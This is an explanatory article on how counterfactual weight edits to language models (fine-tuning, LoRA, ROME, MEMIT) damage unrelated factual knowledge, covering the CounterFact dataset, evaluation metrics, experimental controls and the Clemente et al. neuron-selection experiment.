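# How Counterfactual Edits to a Language Model Damage Its Unrelated Factual Knowledge

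## How a language model holds facts and what an edit changes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training on large amounts of text gives it facts as well as grammar. After "The capital of France is", for example, it puts most of the probability on "Paris". Developers and researchers sometimes want to change one such answer without training a new model. A counterfactual edit changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to make it give a false answer in place of the true one it learned. Even when the edit works, the model can start to fail on unrelated facts. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60 per cent after only 10 to 100 updates that contradicted what a model had learned.

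### Facts and the prompts that test them

Research on editing defines a fact narrowly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In (France, capital, Paris), France is what the statement is about, "capital" is the property asked for, and Paris is the answer. To test whether a model holds a fact, an experimenter turns the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and checks whether the model continues with "Seattle".

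This test is fairly crude. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that a model can complete one phrasing of a fact correctly and fail on another. A human reader would also take "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" to express the same fact, but changing both in a model takes two separate edits. In an experiment, then, "a fact" means a link from one cue to one answer, tested with a handful of sentences.

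### No fact has a slot of its own

A language model uses the same weights for many facts, whereas a database keeps each fact in its own row, which can be corrected without changing the others. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model used in much of the early editing work, has 1.5 billion weights, and it uses the same ones to process sentences about the Space Needle, Paris, and soup.

Some parts of the network matter more than others for recalling facts. GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a stack of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements and ran the model on each in three ways: normally, with random noise added to the subject's name, and with the same noise but a single internal state restored to its normal value.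 The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention parts only 1.6. This is decent evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network play a large part in recalling a subject's properties.

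In the standard picture of how feed-forward layers might hold facts, which goes back to work by Geva and colleagues, each layer acts as a key-value memory. The first half of the layer turns the incoming state, such as the state at the end of "Space Needle", into a pattern of numbers called the key. The second half turns the key into another pattern, the value, which carries properties of the subject. The layer adds the value to the running state, and later layers extract the answer from that state.

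The memory uses a single grid of numbers to produce the value for every key, rather than storing each value separately. Subjects with similar keys therefore tend to get similar values, which is useful when the subjects really are alike. But changing the grid for one key generally changes the values for other keys too, and tends to change them most for keys that overlap heavily with the edited one.

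In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, then prompted it about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the edit didn't mention. Before the edit, the model described Millikan as an astronomer, which was already not quite right. With two of the editing methods tested, the edited model described him as working in medicine, and with one of these it added that his expertise was the immune system.

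### Why anyone edits, and how

Editing is useful because models go out of date, and retraining a large one can cost too much to repeat whenever facts change. Meng and colleagues also suggest using edits to add specialized knowledge the model never learned, or facts about a company's own products. Edits can correct errors too.

Experimenters teach models falsehoods, which none of those uses requires, because a planted falsehood is easy to trace. If a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome after an edit, the edit is almost certainly the cause, since hardly any training text puts the tower there. The effect of a true update is harder to isolate because the model may already have been leaning toward the right answer. Meng and colleagues present their editing method as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and warn that it could also be used to insert deliberate misinformation.

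Three ways of changing the weights come up again and again.

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training, using the new statement as the training text. In each round, the experimenter measures the probability the model gives the wanted answer and adjusts every weight slightly to raise it. After enough rounds, the model gives the new answer. Unless the experimenter mixes in other material, the training covers only the new fact, so nothing prevents the model's other answers from changing.

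LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition is the product of two thin grids of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, which holds a million numbers, the thin grids might be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000. Training adjusts the thin grids, and their product is also 1,000 by 1,000, so the model can add it to the original weights. The addition acts on every input that passes through the layer, whether or not the input concerns the edited fact, so it can change unrelated answers too. Because the original weights stay fixed, removing the addition restores the old model exactly.

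Direct weight editors skip most of the training. ROME, from the first paper by Meng and colleagues, picks one feed-forward layer and finds the key that the subject's name produces there. It then searches for a value that would make the model output the new object, and uses a formula to compute a change to the layer's grid of weights that links the key to the value while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor. MEMIT, from the second paper by Meng and colleagues, spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-weight model) and can write thousands of facts in one batch. A related family, which includes MEND, trains a second network to predict the weight change instead of deriving it from a formula.

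### False, contradicting and novel

Training raises the probability of whatever text the experimenter supplies, using the same arithmetic whether the text is true or false. So the falsehood of a counterfactual edit does not itself cause damage. True and false edits can differ, though, in whether the model already gives another answer to the question.

A contradicting update replaces an answer the model already gives, whether the update is true or false. Clemente and colleagues call such updates "dissonant" and give the example of Pluto, which people once learned was a planet and later learned was not. Similarly, when a country gets a new head of government, the update is true but contradicts what any model trained before the change learned. A novel update adds a claim about something for which the model had no earlier answer, and that claim can also be false.

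| Update | True? | Model's earlier answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in Paris | No | Seattle | Contradicting; a counterfactual edit |
| Pluto is not a planet | Yes | Pluto is a planet | Contradicting |
| Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan | No; the person is invented | None | Novel |
| The name of a comet discovered after training ended | Yes | None | Novel |

The name Sylvan Myrthil comes from Clemente and colleagues, who needed facts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They had a language model rewrite real statements with imaginary names, so that a sentence about the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux became one about Myrthil's. Some results are stranger, such as a sentence about reaching the Autonomous University of Madrid that became one about the Floating Academia of Zephyria and its Cloud Realms. Such sentences contradict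 nothing, but they also read quite unlike ordinary statements of fact, so any difference between their effects and those of contradicting updates may not be due to contradiction alone.

The same paper also distinguishes familiar facts, which repeat what the model already holds, so updating on them doesn't require the model to give a new answer.

### The CounterFact dataset

Most experiments on counterfactual edits use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published alongside ROME. It has 21,919 records, built from an earlier set of paraphrased prompts and from Wikidata, the public database of structured facts. Each record specifies one false fact to edit into the model and includes the prompts needed to check the edit's effects.

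Record 1067 concerns Gazi University, which is in Ankara. The requested edit makes "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" continue with "Glasgow". The false answer is always an object that other records use with the same relation, so a city replaces a city and the edited sentence stays grammatical and superficially plausible. Two rewordings, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", test whether the model still gives the new answer when the wording changes. Ten more prompts are about other organizations headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, and their answers should not change. The record includes these neighbors because subjects close to the edited one inside the model are the most likely to change along with it. It also has open-ended prompts, such as one about how to get to the university's headquarters, to test whether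 the model also uses Glasgow in free text.

Despite the dataset's name, some of its records do not contradict what a given model holds. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in about 22 per cent of the records tested, and GPT-J did so in about 16 per cent. In those cases the model had no correct answer to overwrite. The smallest GPT-2 holds so few of these facts that Clemente and colleagues could extract only 600 for their set of familiar ones. For their test of contradicting updates, they first trained the model on a batch of facts and then contradicted those, which ensured that the model had facts to contradict.

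CounterFact is four years old and consists of single short sentences, but researchers still use it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests variants of ROME on 100 CounterFact records.

### Catastrophic interference

Researchers worried that new learning might wreck old learning in a neural network long before there were language models. In the 1980s, psychologists were using small networks as models of human memory, and in 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem catastrophic interference. It is also commonly called catastrophic forgetting.

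*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known simulation. They trained a network on the 17 sums for adding one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums for adding two and kept testing it on the old ones. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. Five rounds later it was 1 per cent, and by round 15 the network got none right.

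In a second simulation, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network to give new responses to old cues. They based it on a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once they had learned the second. The network lost practically the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right, even though its input included a signal for which list to answer from, so it could in principle have kept both.

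A counterfactual edit resembles the word-list simulation because it pairs an old cue with a new response, usually without any signal that would let the model keep both. The old response is meant to be lost, since someone who edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris wants it to stop answering "Seattle". The addition simulation is closer to the damage that edits do to unrelated facts. Every sum in both sets was true, and learning that 5+2 is 7 gives no reason to change the answer to 5+1. The network still lost the old answers, so forgetting on that scale does not require a contradiction, at least in a small network.

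Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a range of networks tested on recognition tasks. According to French, both papers attributed this loss to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalize from the examples it has seen to new ones.

It is less clear how far this applies to a large language model. The networks of 1989 were tiny and had no prior training. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when a network was first trained on a random sample from a domain with plenty of regular structure. A language model has had far more pretraining of this kind than any network of that period, which would be a reason to expect it to learn a few new facts without much trouble. But *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still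 describes deep networks as almost entirely unable to learn one thing after another without forgetting what they learned before.

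## How damage to unrelated facts is measured

To find out whether an edit damages a language model's knowledge of unrelated facts, an experimenter asks the model the same questions before and after the edit and compares the answers. The same edit can look harmless or ruinous depending on which questions the experimenter picks and how they score the answers.

### Counting the facts that go missing

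Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, use a careful version of the procedure. They start from a graph of 432,562 verified facts and leave out questions with several equally good answers, because a switch from one right answer to another would look like damage. They ask the model about facts connected to the one they plan to edit and keep only the questions it answers correctly. Then they apply the edit, for example by fine-tuning the model to name Lyon as the capital of France, and check that Lyon now scores higher than the other candidate answers. Finally, they repeat those questions word for word and count how many the model now gets wrong.

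The wording of the prompts matters because models are sensitive to it. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" and then prompted the model with "The architect of Villa Kampen is". Even when the edit had worked on the question, the model failed to complete the sentence correctly about 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter who changed the wording between the two rounds of testing could easily mistake such a failure for forgetting.

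The count gives two figures, which always add up to one:

retention = (facts right before and after) ÷ (facts right before)

flip rate = (facts right before, wrong after) ÷ (facts right before)

Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 1,000 facts before and after an edit. The model answers 600 correctly before the edit. Afterward, it still answers 480 of those correctly, along with 30 that it used to get wrong.

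| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

The model still correctly answers 480 of the 600 questions it got right before the edit, so retention is 80 per cent and the flip rate is 20 per cent. Raw accuracy, the share of all 1,000 questions that the model gets right, falls from 60 to 51 per cent. An experimenter could correctly report this as a drop in accuracy of 9 percentage points, or of 15 per cent, since 51 is 15 per cent less than 60. The experimenter could also correctly report that the model lost a fifth of the facts it knew, or divide the 120 lost facts by all 1,000 questions and report a loss of 12 per cent.

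The flip rate is the most direct measure of what an edit destroys. Raw accuracy includes the 400 facts that the model didn't know before the edit and so couldn't lose, and it lets the 30 gains cancel 30 of the losses. It understates the damage even more when the model knew fewer facts to begin with. If the model had known only 100 of the 1,000 facts and lost every one, raw accuracy would have fallen by just 10 points.

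The gains are still worth reporting because they help interpret the losses. An edit about the capital of France shouldn't teach a model 30 unrelated facts, so most of these gains were probably near-ties, where a small change to the weights was enough to change the top answer. Some of the 120 losses are probably near-ties too, but the flip rate counts them in full, even though the correct answer may have been only slightly ahead before the edit.

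Clemente and colleagues avoid part of the denominator problem by first training the model on the 2,000 facts they plan to track. The model then knows nearly all of them, so raw accuracy and retention are almost the same.

Many papers report locality instead, though they don't all define it the same way. One version is the share of prompts outside the edit's target on which the model gives the same output as before, right or wrong, so correcting an old error lowers the score. In the worked example, suppose the model repeats its old wrong answer on 300 of the 370 questions that it gets wrong both times. Locality is then (480 + 300) ÷ 1,000, or 78 per cent.

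### Whether the edit worked, and how papers combine the scores

A measure of damage means little without a measure of whether the edit took hold. Edit success is the number of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer, divided by the number of edited facts. Paraphrase generalization is the same fraction with the question reworded. In the CounterFact dataset, Meng and colleagues define both by comparing two probabilities, where "old" is the true answer and "new" is the false one that the edit puts in:

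edit success = share of edited prompts with P(new) > P(old)

paraphrase score = share of reworded prompts with P(new) > P(old)

neighborhood score = share of neighbor prompts with P(old) > P(new)

The neighborhood score is their measure of locality, taken on prompts like those about other Ankara organizations in the Gazi University record.

They combine the three into a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low:

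S = 3 ÷ (1/E + 1/G + 1/L)

Here E is edit success, G the paraphrase score and L the neighborhood score. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100, 96.6 and 10.3 per cent, so every edit worked but the model got nearly 90 per cent of the neighbor prompts wrong. The harmonic mean of these scores is 25.5, far below the plain average of 69. But GPT-J with no edit scores 23.6, because it keeps the neighboring facts and fails to give the new answers. Since the combined score puts an unedited model within two points of a badly damaged one, its three components need to be reported with it.

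Clemente and colleagues also use a harmonic mean, but they replace the neighborhood score with accuracy on the unrelated facts they track, so their combined score measures a different kind of damage.

Losing facts is also different from losing the ability to produce sensible text. General-ability checks compare the model's score on some other task before and after editing:

change in ability = score after − score before

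Gupta and colleagues use four classification tasks, each with 200 test examples: judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Meng and colleagues also measure how varied the model's text is, since damaged models often repeat themselves. For the fine-tuned GPT-J, this measure fell from 622 to 388. After they edited GPT-2 XL with one method, it wrote a passage about Pierre Curie that ended up repeating the word "medicine". A model in that state fails factual questions for reasons largely unrelated to any particular fact.

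Zhang and colleagues check for general collapse by asking 50 unrelated factual questions. That many questions can detect a collapse but can't rule out smaller damage. Even if a model kept all 50 answers, the true flip rate among such facts could be almost 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Neighboring facts and distant ones

How harmful an edit looks depends a lot on how close the test questions are to the edited fact. Meng and colleagues ran one test on zsRE, an older question-answering dataset that pairs each edit with a randomly chosen unrelated question. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 per cent of these correctly before editing. After edits by seven methods, the figure ranged from 23.2 to 24.9 per cent, so none of the methods seemed to do much harm. But on CounterFact's neighbor prompts, plain fine-tuning of the same model cut the score from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent.

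They concluded that the random questions were not a sensitive measure of damage. Neighboring facts are more likely to show damage, but a neighborhood score doesn't measure damage to everything else. An edit that moves one organization from Ankara to Glasgow might also move other Ankara organizations without affecting what the model knows about chemistry. A long run of training might instead cause slight damage across all of the model's knowledge.

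The one-point fall on random questions after fine-tuning is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model knew only about a quarter of the answers. The fall amounts to about 4 per cent of what it knew, and any gains would have hidden further losses.

### Comparing two answers

Another weakness of the neighborhood score is that it compares only two possible answers. Suppose that after the Gazi University edit the model gives the Turkish Red Crescent's headquarters as Istanbul with 60 per cent probability, Ankara with 3 per cent and Glasgow with 1 per cent. The model's most likely answer is wrong, but the prompt passes because Ankara is more probable than Glasgow. A prompt can also pass by a small margin. Before any edit, GPT-J passes 83 per cent of the neighbor prompts, but the true answer is on average only 7.3 percentage points more probable than the false one.

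Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) how much damage the standard test could miss. They edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts" and built a stricter test, CounterFact+, that puts the edited statement in front of each neighbor prompt. If an edit makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, for example, the test puts that false statement before a prompt for Montesquieu's native language.

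For GPT-J, with one edit at a time, the share of neighbor prompts passed was:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

MEMIT looks best on the standard test, scoring barely below the unedited model, but constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight may move, does best on the stricter one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the same change in ranking in GPT-2 XL, where ROME's score fell from 76 per cent on the standard test to 14 per cent on the stricter one.

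The unedited model also loses 20 points, though, because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Putting "English" right before a question about someone's native language makes any model more likely to answer "English". It is fairer to compare each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. ROME then scores 4 points lower on the standard test and 30 points lower on the stricter one, while constrained fine-tuning scores 4 and 9 points lower. This is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT have side effects the standard test misses, at least when the edited subject is mentioned nearby. It doesn't show that a model edited with ROME would get Montesquieu wrong in a conversation that never mentions Darrieux.

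To pick up changes in answers other than the old and new ones, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compare the model's whole distribution over next words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ P\*(w))

P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit, P\*(w) is the probability after it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the edit changes nothing. On GPT-J, it was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on the standard test for ROME, and about eleven times as large for MEMIT. This measure would detect the shift to Istanbul that the neighborhood score misses, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it is better for flagging possible damage than for counting lost facts.

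### Letting the model write its own answer

Most people use a language model by asking it something and reading what it writes, but many editing tests are much easier for the model than this. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual editing tests with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes freely and another language model marks the result. For six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, average edit success was 38.5 per cent with question answering, compared with roughly 96 per cent under the usual tests. Each edit was a single change to a fresh copy of the model.

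A large part of the gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct answer's earlier words when the model predicts each word. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and, for simplicity, that the model predicts whole words. If its first word is "Marie", the test counts one mistake but still supplies "Wilhelm" for the next prediction. The model will then probably predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly, so it scores two words out of three on a question it would have answered wrongly on its own.

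The test also usually cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of an edited model that answers a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting this off after two words leaves "April 1st", which is scored as fully correct.

They then changed these conditions one at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. When the prompt included a short instruction, as in normal use, letting the model continue from its own words instead of the correct ones lowered measured edit success from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent for ROME and from 83.8 to 59.2 per cent for WISE, which keeps edited weights in a separate memory. Letting the answer run to its natural end lowered it more, from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent for ROME and from 48.2 to 10.8 per cent for WISE. Giving no credit for partly correct answers made a smaller difference,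 generally less than 12 points.

Those figures are for edit success, but lenient marking also inflates locality scores. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, WISE scored 74.3 per cent on unrelated questions under the usual test and 10.4 per cent when the model wrote freely. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the same change of test lowered the score for a form of fine-tuning from 42.0 to 7.2 per cent.

Free writing is the better test of what a user would get, but it doesn't cleanly measure lost facts. Some edited models in the study answered the Nobel question with Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. These models can plainly still produce the name, but the edit has damaged their ability to stop. Marking such an answer wrong counts a failure to stop as a missing fact. Reporting two scores, one for the output cut to the correct answer's length and one for everything the model writes before it stops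 on its own, helps separate the two problems.

Exact match, which requires an answer to agree with the reference word for word, has a similar problem. It counts a switch from "USA" to "the United States" as an error, even though both names refer to the same country. Zhang and colleagues accept alternative names for this reason. Yang and colleagues use a language model to grade answers, and found that it agreed with human judges better than exact match did. However answers are graded, a wrong one shows only that the model didn't produce the fact when asked. Finding out whether the fact is still in the weights requires other tests, such as examining log-probabilities and internal states.

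### One edit or a thousand

Many early results came from making one edit, testing the model, and restoring the original weights before the next edit. In real use, edits would accumulate in one model. Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had got wrong, and had the model write its answers freely. Locality was 92.9 per cent after single edits and 0.1 per cent after 1,000 edits to the same copy.

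After a single edit, the model fails about 7 per cent of unrelated questions under the stricter test, but under 1 per cent under the usual lenient one, which gives a locality of 99.1 per cent. Some single edits do far more damage. One CounterFact edit by fine-tuning left Llama-3-8b with a locality of 13.8 per cent.

Edit success is a poor warning signal because it can stay high while the damage builds up. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J one fact after another, with four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records. Almost every new edit worked until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run. The neighborhood score had been falling all along, and by the breaking point the model was close to useless.

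CounterFact's edits are artificial falsehoods, and real updates might do less damage. Thede, Roth and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025) with WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs taken from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The changes include both corrections to old entries and facts that were new to the database. To test locality, they pair an update with a question that has a similar subject and relation but a different answer. Other questions reword the update, ask it in the voice of a pirate or a detective, or combine two updates. For example, if the updates are that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, the model has to name the maker of the thing that podcasts are named after.

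Even with realistic facts, Llama-2-7b's accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred updates under the direct weight editors ROME, R-ROME (an improved version of ROME) and MEMIT. LoRA did better for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then fell to the unedited model's level or below, especially on locality and the joined questions. The number of updates makes this test harder than most, but it tests keeping a model up to date more than contradicting what the model has learned. The five models tested failed about 82 per cent of the update questions before any editing, and a failed question doesn't show whether the model had an old answer or none.

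For comparison, Thede and colleagues also stored the updates outside the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and had a search tool add the two most similar updates to each prompt. Accuracy on reworded questions from earlier months still fell as the store filled up, because the search increasingly retrieved the wrong entries. So a falling score on old questions doesn't by itself show that the model has forgotten anything.

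### Perfect locality from doing nothing

An editing method can leave unrelated facts intact because its edits fail. GRACE, which keeps edits in a lookup table outside the original weights, scored 100 per cent on locality after 1,000 edits in all three models that Yang and colleagues tested on their own set of questions. But when the models wrote their answers freely, its edit success was about 2 per cent. In one of Clemente and colleagues' comparisons, MEMIT kept 96 per cent of the old facts after ten edits, but none of the edits worked.

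Results like these also distort averages. Yang and colleagues report a mean locality of 21.3 per cent for 1,000 edits made one after another, but most of that average comes from GRACE. The mean for the other methods is around 4 per cent.

The same problem can arise with WISE at larger scale. In Thede and colleagues' test, WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy gradually returned to its pre-editing level over the first 10,000 updates. An experimenter who measured only damage at that point might call the method safe.

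### Which facts go on the list

Experimenters can test only some of the facts stored in a model. Clemente and colleagues tracked 2,000 facts, which they point out are a smaller share of the facts stored in GPT-2 XL than of those stored in the smallest GPT-2. When novel updates seemed to do less harm to the larger model, they called the improvement "deceptive" because the edits might have damaged untracked facts.

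How the facts on the list were chosen matters more than how many there are. A random sample of 2,000 facts that the model has learned would estimate a flip rate of 20 per cent to within about two percentage points, whether the model had learned a hundred thousand facts or a hundred million. Clemente and colleagues track facts that they had trained into the model shortly before, and these may be more fragile than, or at least different from, facts that appeared many times in its original training data.

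Random sampling can also miss damage concentrated in a small group of facts. Suppose a model knows ten million facts and an edit wipes out a cluster of 1,000 closely connected ones. A random sample of 2,000 facts would contain, on average, 0.2 damaged ones, so the experimenter would most likely report no damage. It seems best to use both a random sample to measure general damage and a list of facts near the edit to find local damage, and to report the results separately.

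### Controls

The experimenter should ask the unedited and edited models the same questions under the same conditions, including any extra text in the prompt. Otherwise, they will mistake the repetition effect in CounterFact+ for damage. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter should also question the unedited model twice, since some answers will change without an edit. Asking each question in several wordings helps to exclude facts that the model only got right by luck.

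The next control is a sham edit, which applies the same method for the same number of training steps to statements the model already gets right. If unrelated facts flip at the same rate as in the real edit, the damage comes from the training itself rather than the new content. Studies also need to report the rest of the training text. Zhang and colleagues mix 150 questions about each edited fact with 400 neutral factual questions and 100 from other domains, partly to protect unrelated behavior, so their flip rates are for an edit with some protection built in.

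Methods should be compared at similar levels of edit success. Zhang and colleagues report results both for all attempted edits and for only the successful ones. This is useful because the failed edits may be the ones that contradict the facts most strongly encoded in the model. Testing after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, with several random selections of facts, would show whether the damage builds gradually or comes from a single harmful edit.

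Finally, a paper should report how many facts were kept, lost, gained and never known, as in the table in the worked example. Readers can then calculate retention, the flip rate or raw accuracy without guessing which denominator the paper used for its headline figure.

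## The experiment behind the 80 per cent figure

Clemente and colleagues wanted to find out whether a language model can take in new information the way people do. Someone who hears that Pluto is no longer a planet still remembers that it used to count as one, and doesn't forget other things in the process. The researchers needed to know exactly which facts the model held before an update, so they trained it on those facts themselves. Clemente's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Cognitive Aware Incremental Knowledge Update of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the procedure most fully, but covers an earlier version of the experiment.

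### Three rounds of training

Most of the work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights in 12 layers. Smaller parts use GPT-2 XL, which is about 13 times as large, and GPT-J, which is about 50 times as large.

In the main experiment, the authors first train the model on 2,000 true "old" facts from CounterFact, then on 1,000 other "new" facts. Finally, they train it on a false answer for each new fact. For example, after learning that Gazi University is in Ankara, the model has to learn that it is in Glasgow. After each update, the authors test the model on the 2,000 old facts, which do not appear in the later training. They repeat the experiment five times with different sets of facts and report the average and the spread. Smaller versions keep the 2,000 old facts but use only 10 or 100 new ones.

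The authors call the old facts "completely unrelated" to the contradicted ones. This is true in that changing one gives no reason to change another. But both sets come from the same dataset, where many records share a relation, so a run that teaches the model new mother tongues for some people probably also tests it on the mother tongues of others. Such facts, like CounterFact's neighbor prompts, may be more vulnerable to an edit than less similar facts.

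Clemente gives the training settings in the thesis. The model reads each sentence whole, but only its prediction of the answer counts toward the error that training reduces. It trains on the old facts ten times, the new facts ten times and the contradictions twenty times, because the contradictions took longer to learn. Each weight adjustment uses a batch of up to 32 facts. Ten contradictions fit into one batch, so training on them takes 20 adjustments. A hundred take 80, and a thousand take 640.

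The size of each adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate. The authors chose it by checking how well a model could learn 10,000 facts, without considering what else the model might lose. An experimenter who mainly wanted to protect existing knowledge would probably have chosen a lower rate.

### Full fine-tuning on GPT-2 small

After GPT-2 small had learned 1,000 new facts by full fine-tuning, it still got about 93 per cent of the old facts right. Contradicting facts was far more destructive:

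| Contradicting updates | Old facts still right | Edit success | Success on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 44.2% |

Changing ten answers made the model lose about nine in ten of the facts it had learned shortly before. The loss varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2 points with 100 updates and under 1 point with 1,000, so those averages are more precise.

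The authors write that editing fewer facts does less damage. That holds for most of the gentler methods they tried, but not for full fine-tuning, where ten updates did the most harm. The number of facts contradicted therefore doesn't alone determine the size of the loss in these experiments.

The edits were also rather shallow. The model gave nearly every new answer when prompted with the sentence it was trained on, but only about half when the sentence was reworded.

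The 93 per cent figure for new facts may depend on the learning rate. Clemente's thesis reports that full fine-tuning on 1,000 new facts, at a learning rate of 0.001, left the model with only 60 per cent accuracy on the old ones. The paper gives a rate of 0.0005 for GPT-2 small. But its full fine-tuning results for contradicting updates match those in the thesis to the third decimal place, in every average and standard deviation, so they almost certainly come from the original runs. The contrast between 93 and 18 per cent may therefore reflect different learning rates as well as different kinds of update. Within the thesis, the contrast is between 60 and 18 per cent, which is still large.

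### ROME and MEMIT on the same task

The authors also gave the contradictions to two direct weight editors, using a public toolkit called EasyEdit:

| Method | Contradicting updates | Old facts still right | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10 | 96.2% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| ROME | 10 | 89.1% | 24.0% |
| ROME | 100 | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| ROME | 1,000 | 15.2% | 16.0% |

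With MEMIT, retention was high at 10 and 100 updates, but almost none of the edits worked. In the 100-fact version, only two of 500 edits succeeded across all five runs. At 1,000 updates, MEMIT began to change answers, but the model lost about 40 per cent of the old facts. ROME did worse at 1,000 updates. The model lost slightly more old facts than it did with full fine-tuning, and five in six edits failed.

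These rows are weak evidence about the two editors in general. MEMIT had previously written thousands of facts into GPT-J in one batch, so its failure to write ten here is suspicious. Perhaps the toolkit's settings didn't suit GPT-2 small, or perhaps a model that has just been trained on the true answers ten times is unusually hard to edit this way.

### Choosing which neurons may change

If the old facts depend mainly on some of the model's weights, updating other weights might preserve those facts. The researchers tested this idea by freezing most of the network and training only selected parts.

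In the experiment, a "neuron" is a single output of any of the four large grids of weights in each layer. Two of these grids are in the attention part and two are in the feed-forward part. GPT-2 small has about 83,000 such neurons, given its standard dimensions.

While the model learns the old facts, the authors record a gradient for each neuron at every step. The gradient measures how much the model's error would change if the neuron's output changed slightly. They rescale the gradients within each layer, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate, and add them up over the whole round of training:

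H(n) = Σ (G(n, t) − μ(t)) ÷ σ(t)

G(n, t) is the gradient of neuron n at step t, μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients in its layer at that step, and the sum runs over all steps. The authors take a high total as a sign that the neuron did a lot of the learning. They describe the total as a magnitude, but it is only a rough guide because the formula adds positive and negative values, which can cancel. A neuron with a low total may still have contributed to the learning.

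Next, the authors run the incoming facts through the model once and compute the gradients without changing any weights. This picks out the neurons that matter most for the incoming facts. They can then select a fixed number of neurons in several ways:

- Plastic neurons have the lowest totals from the old facts.
- Stubborn neurons have the highest totals from the old facts.
- Candidate neurons have the largest gradients on the incoming facts.
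- Specific neurons have the largest gradients on the incoming facts after the authors remove all the stubborn neurons from the list.

A random selection of neurons served as a control. During training, the researchers computed gradients for the whole network as usual, then set them to zero for every neuron outside the selection before adjusting the weights. They tried selections of 2,000 to 20,000 neurons, or roughly 2 to 24 per cent of the total.

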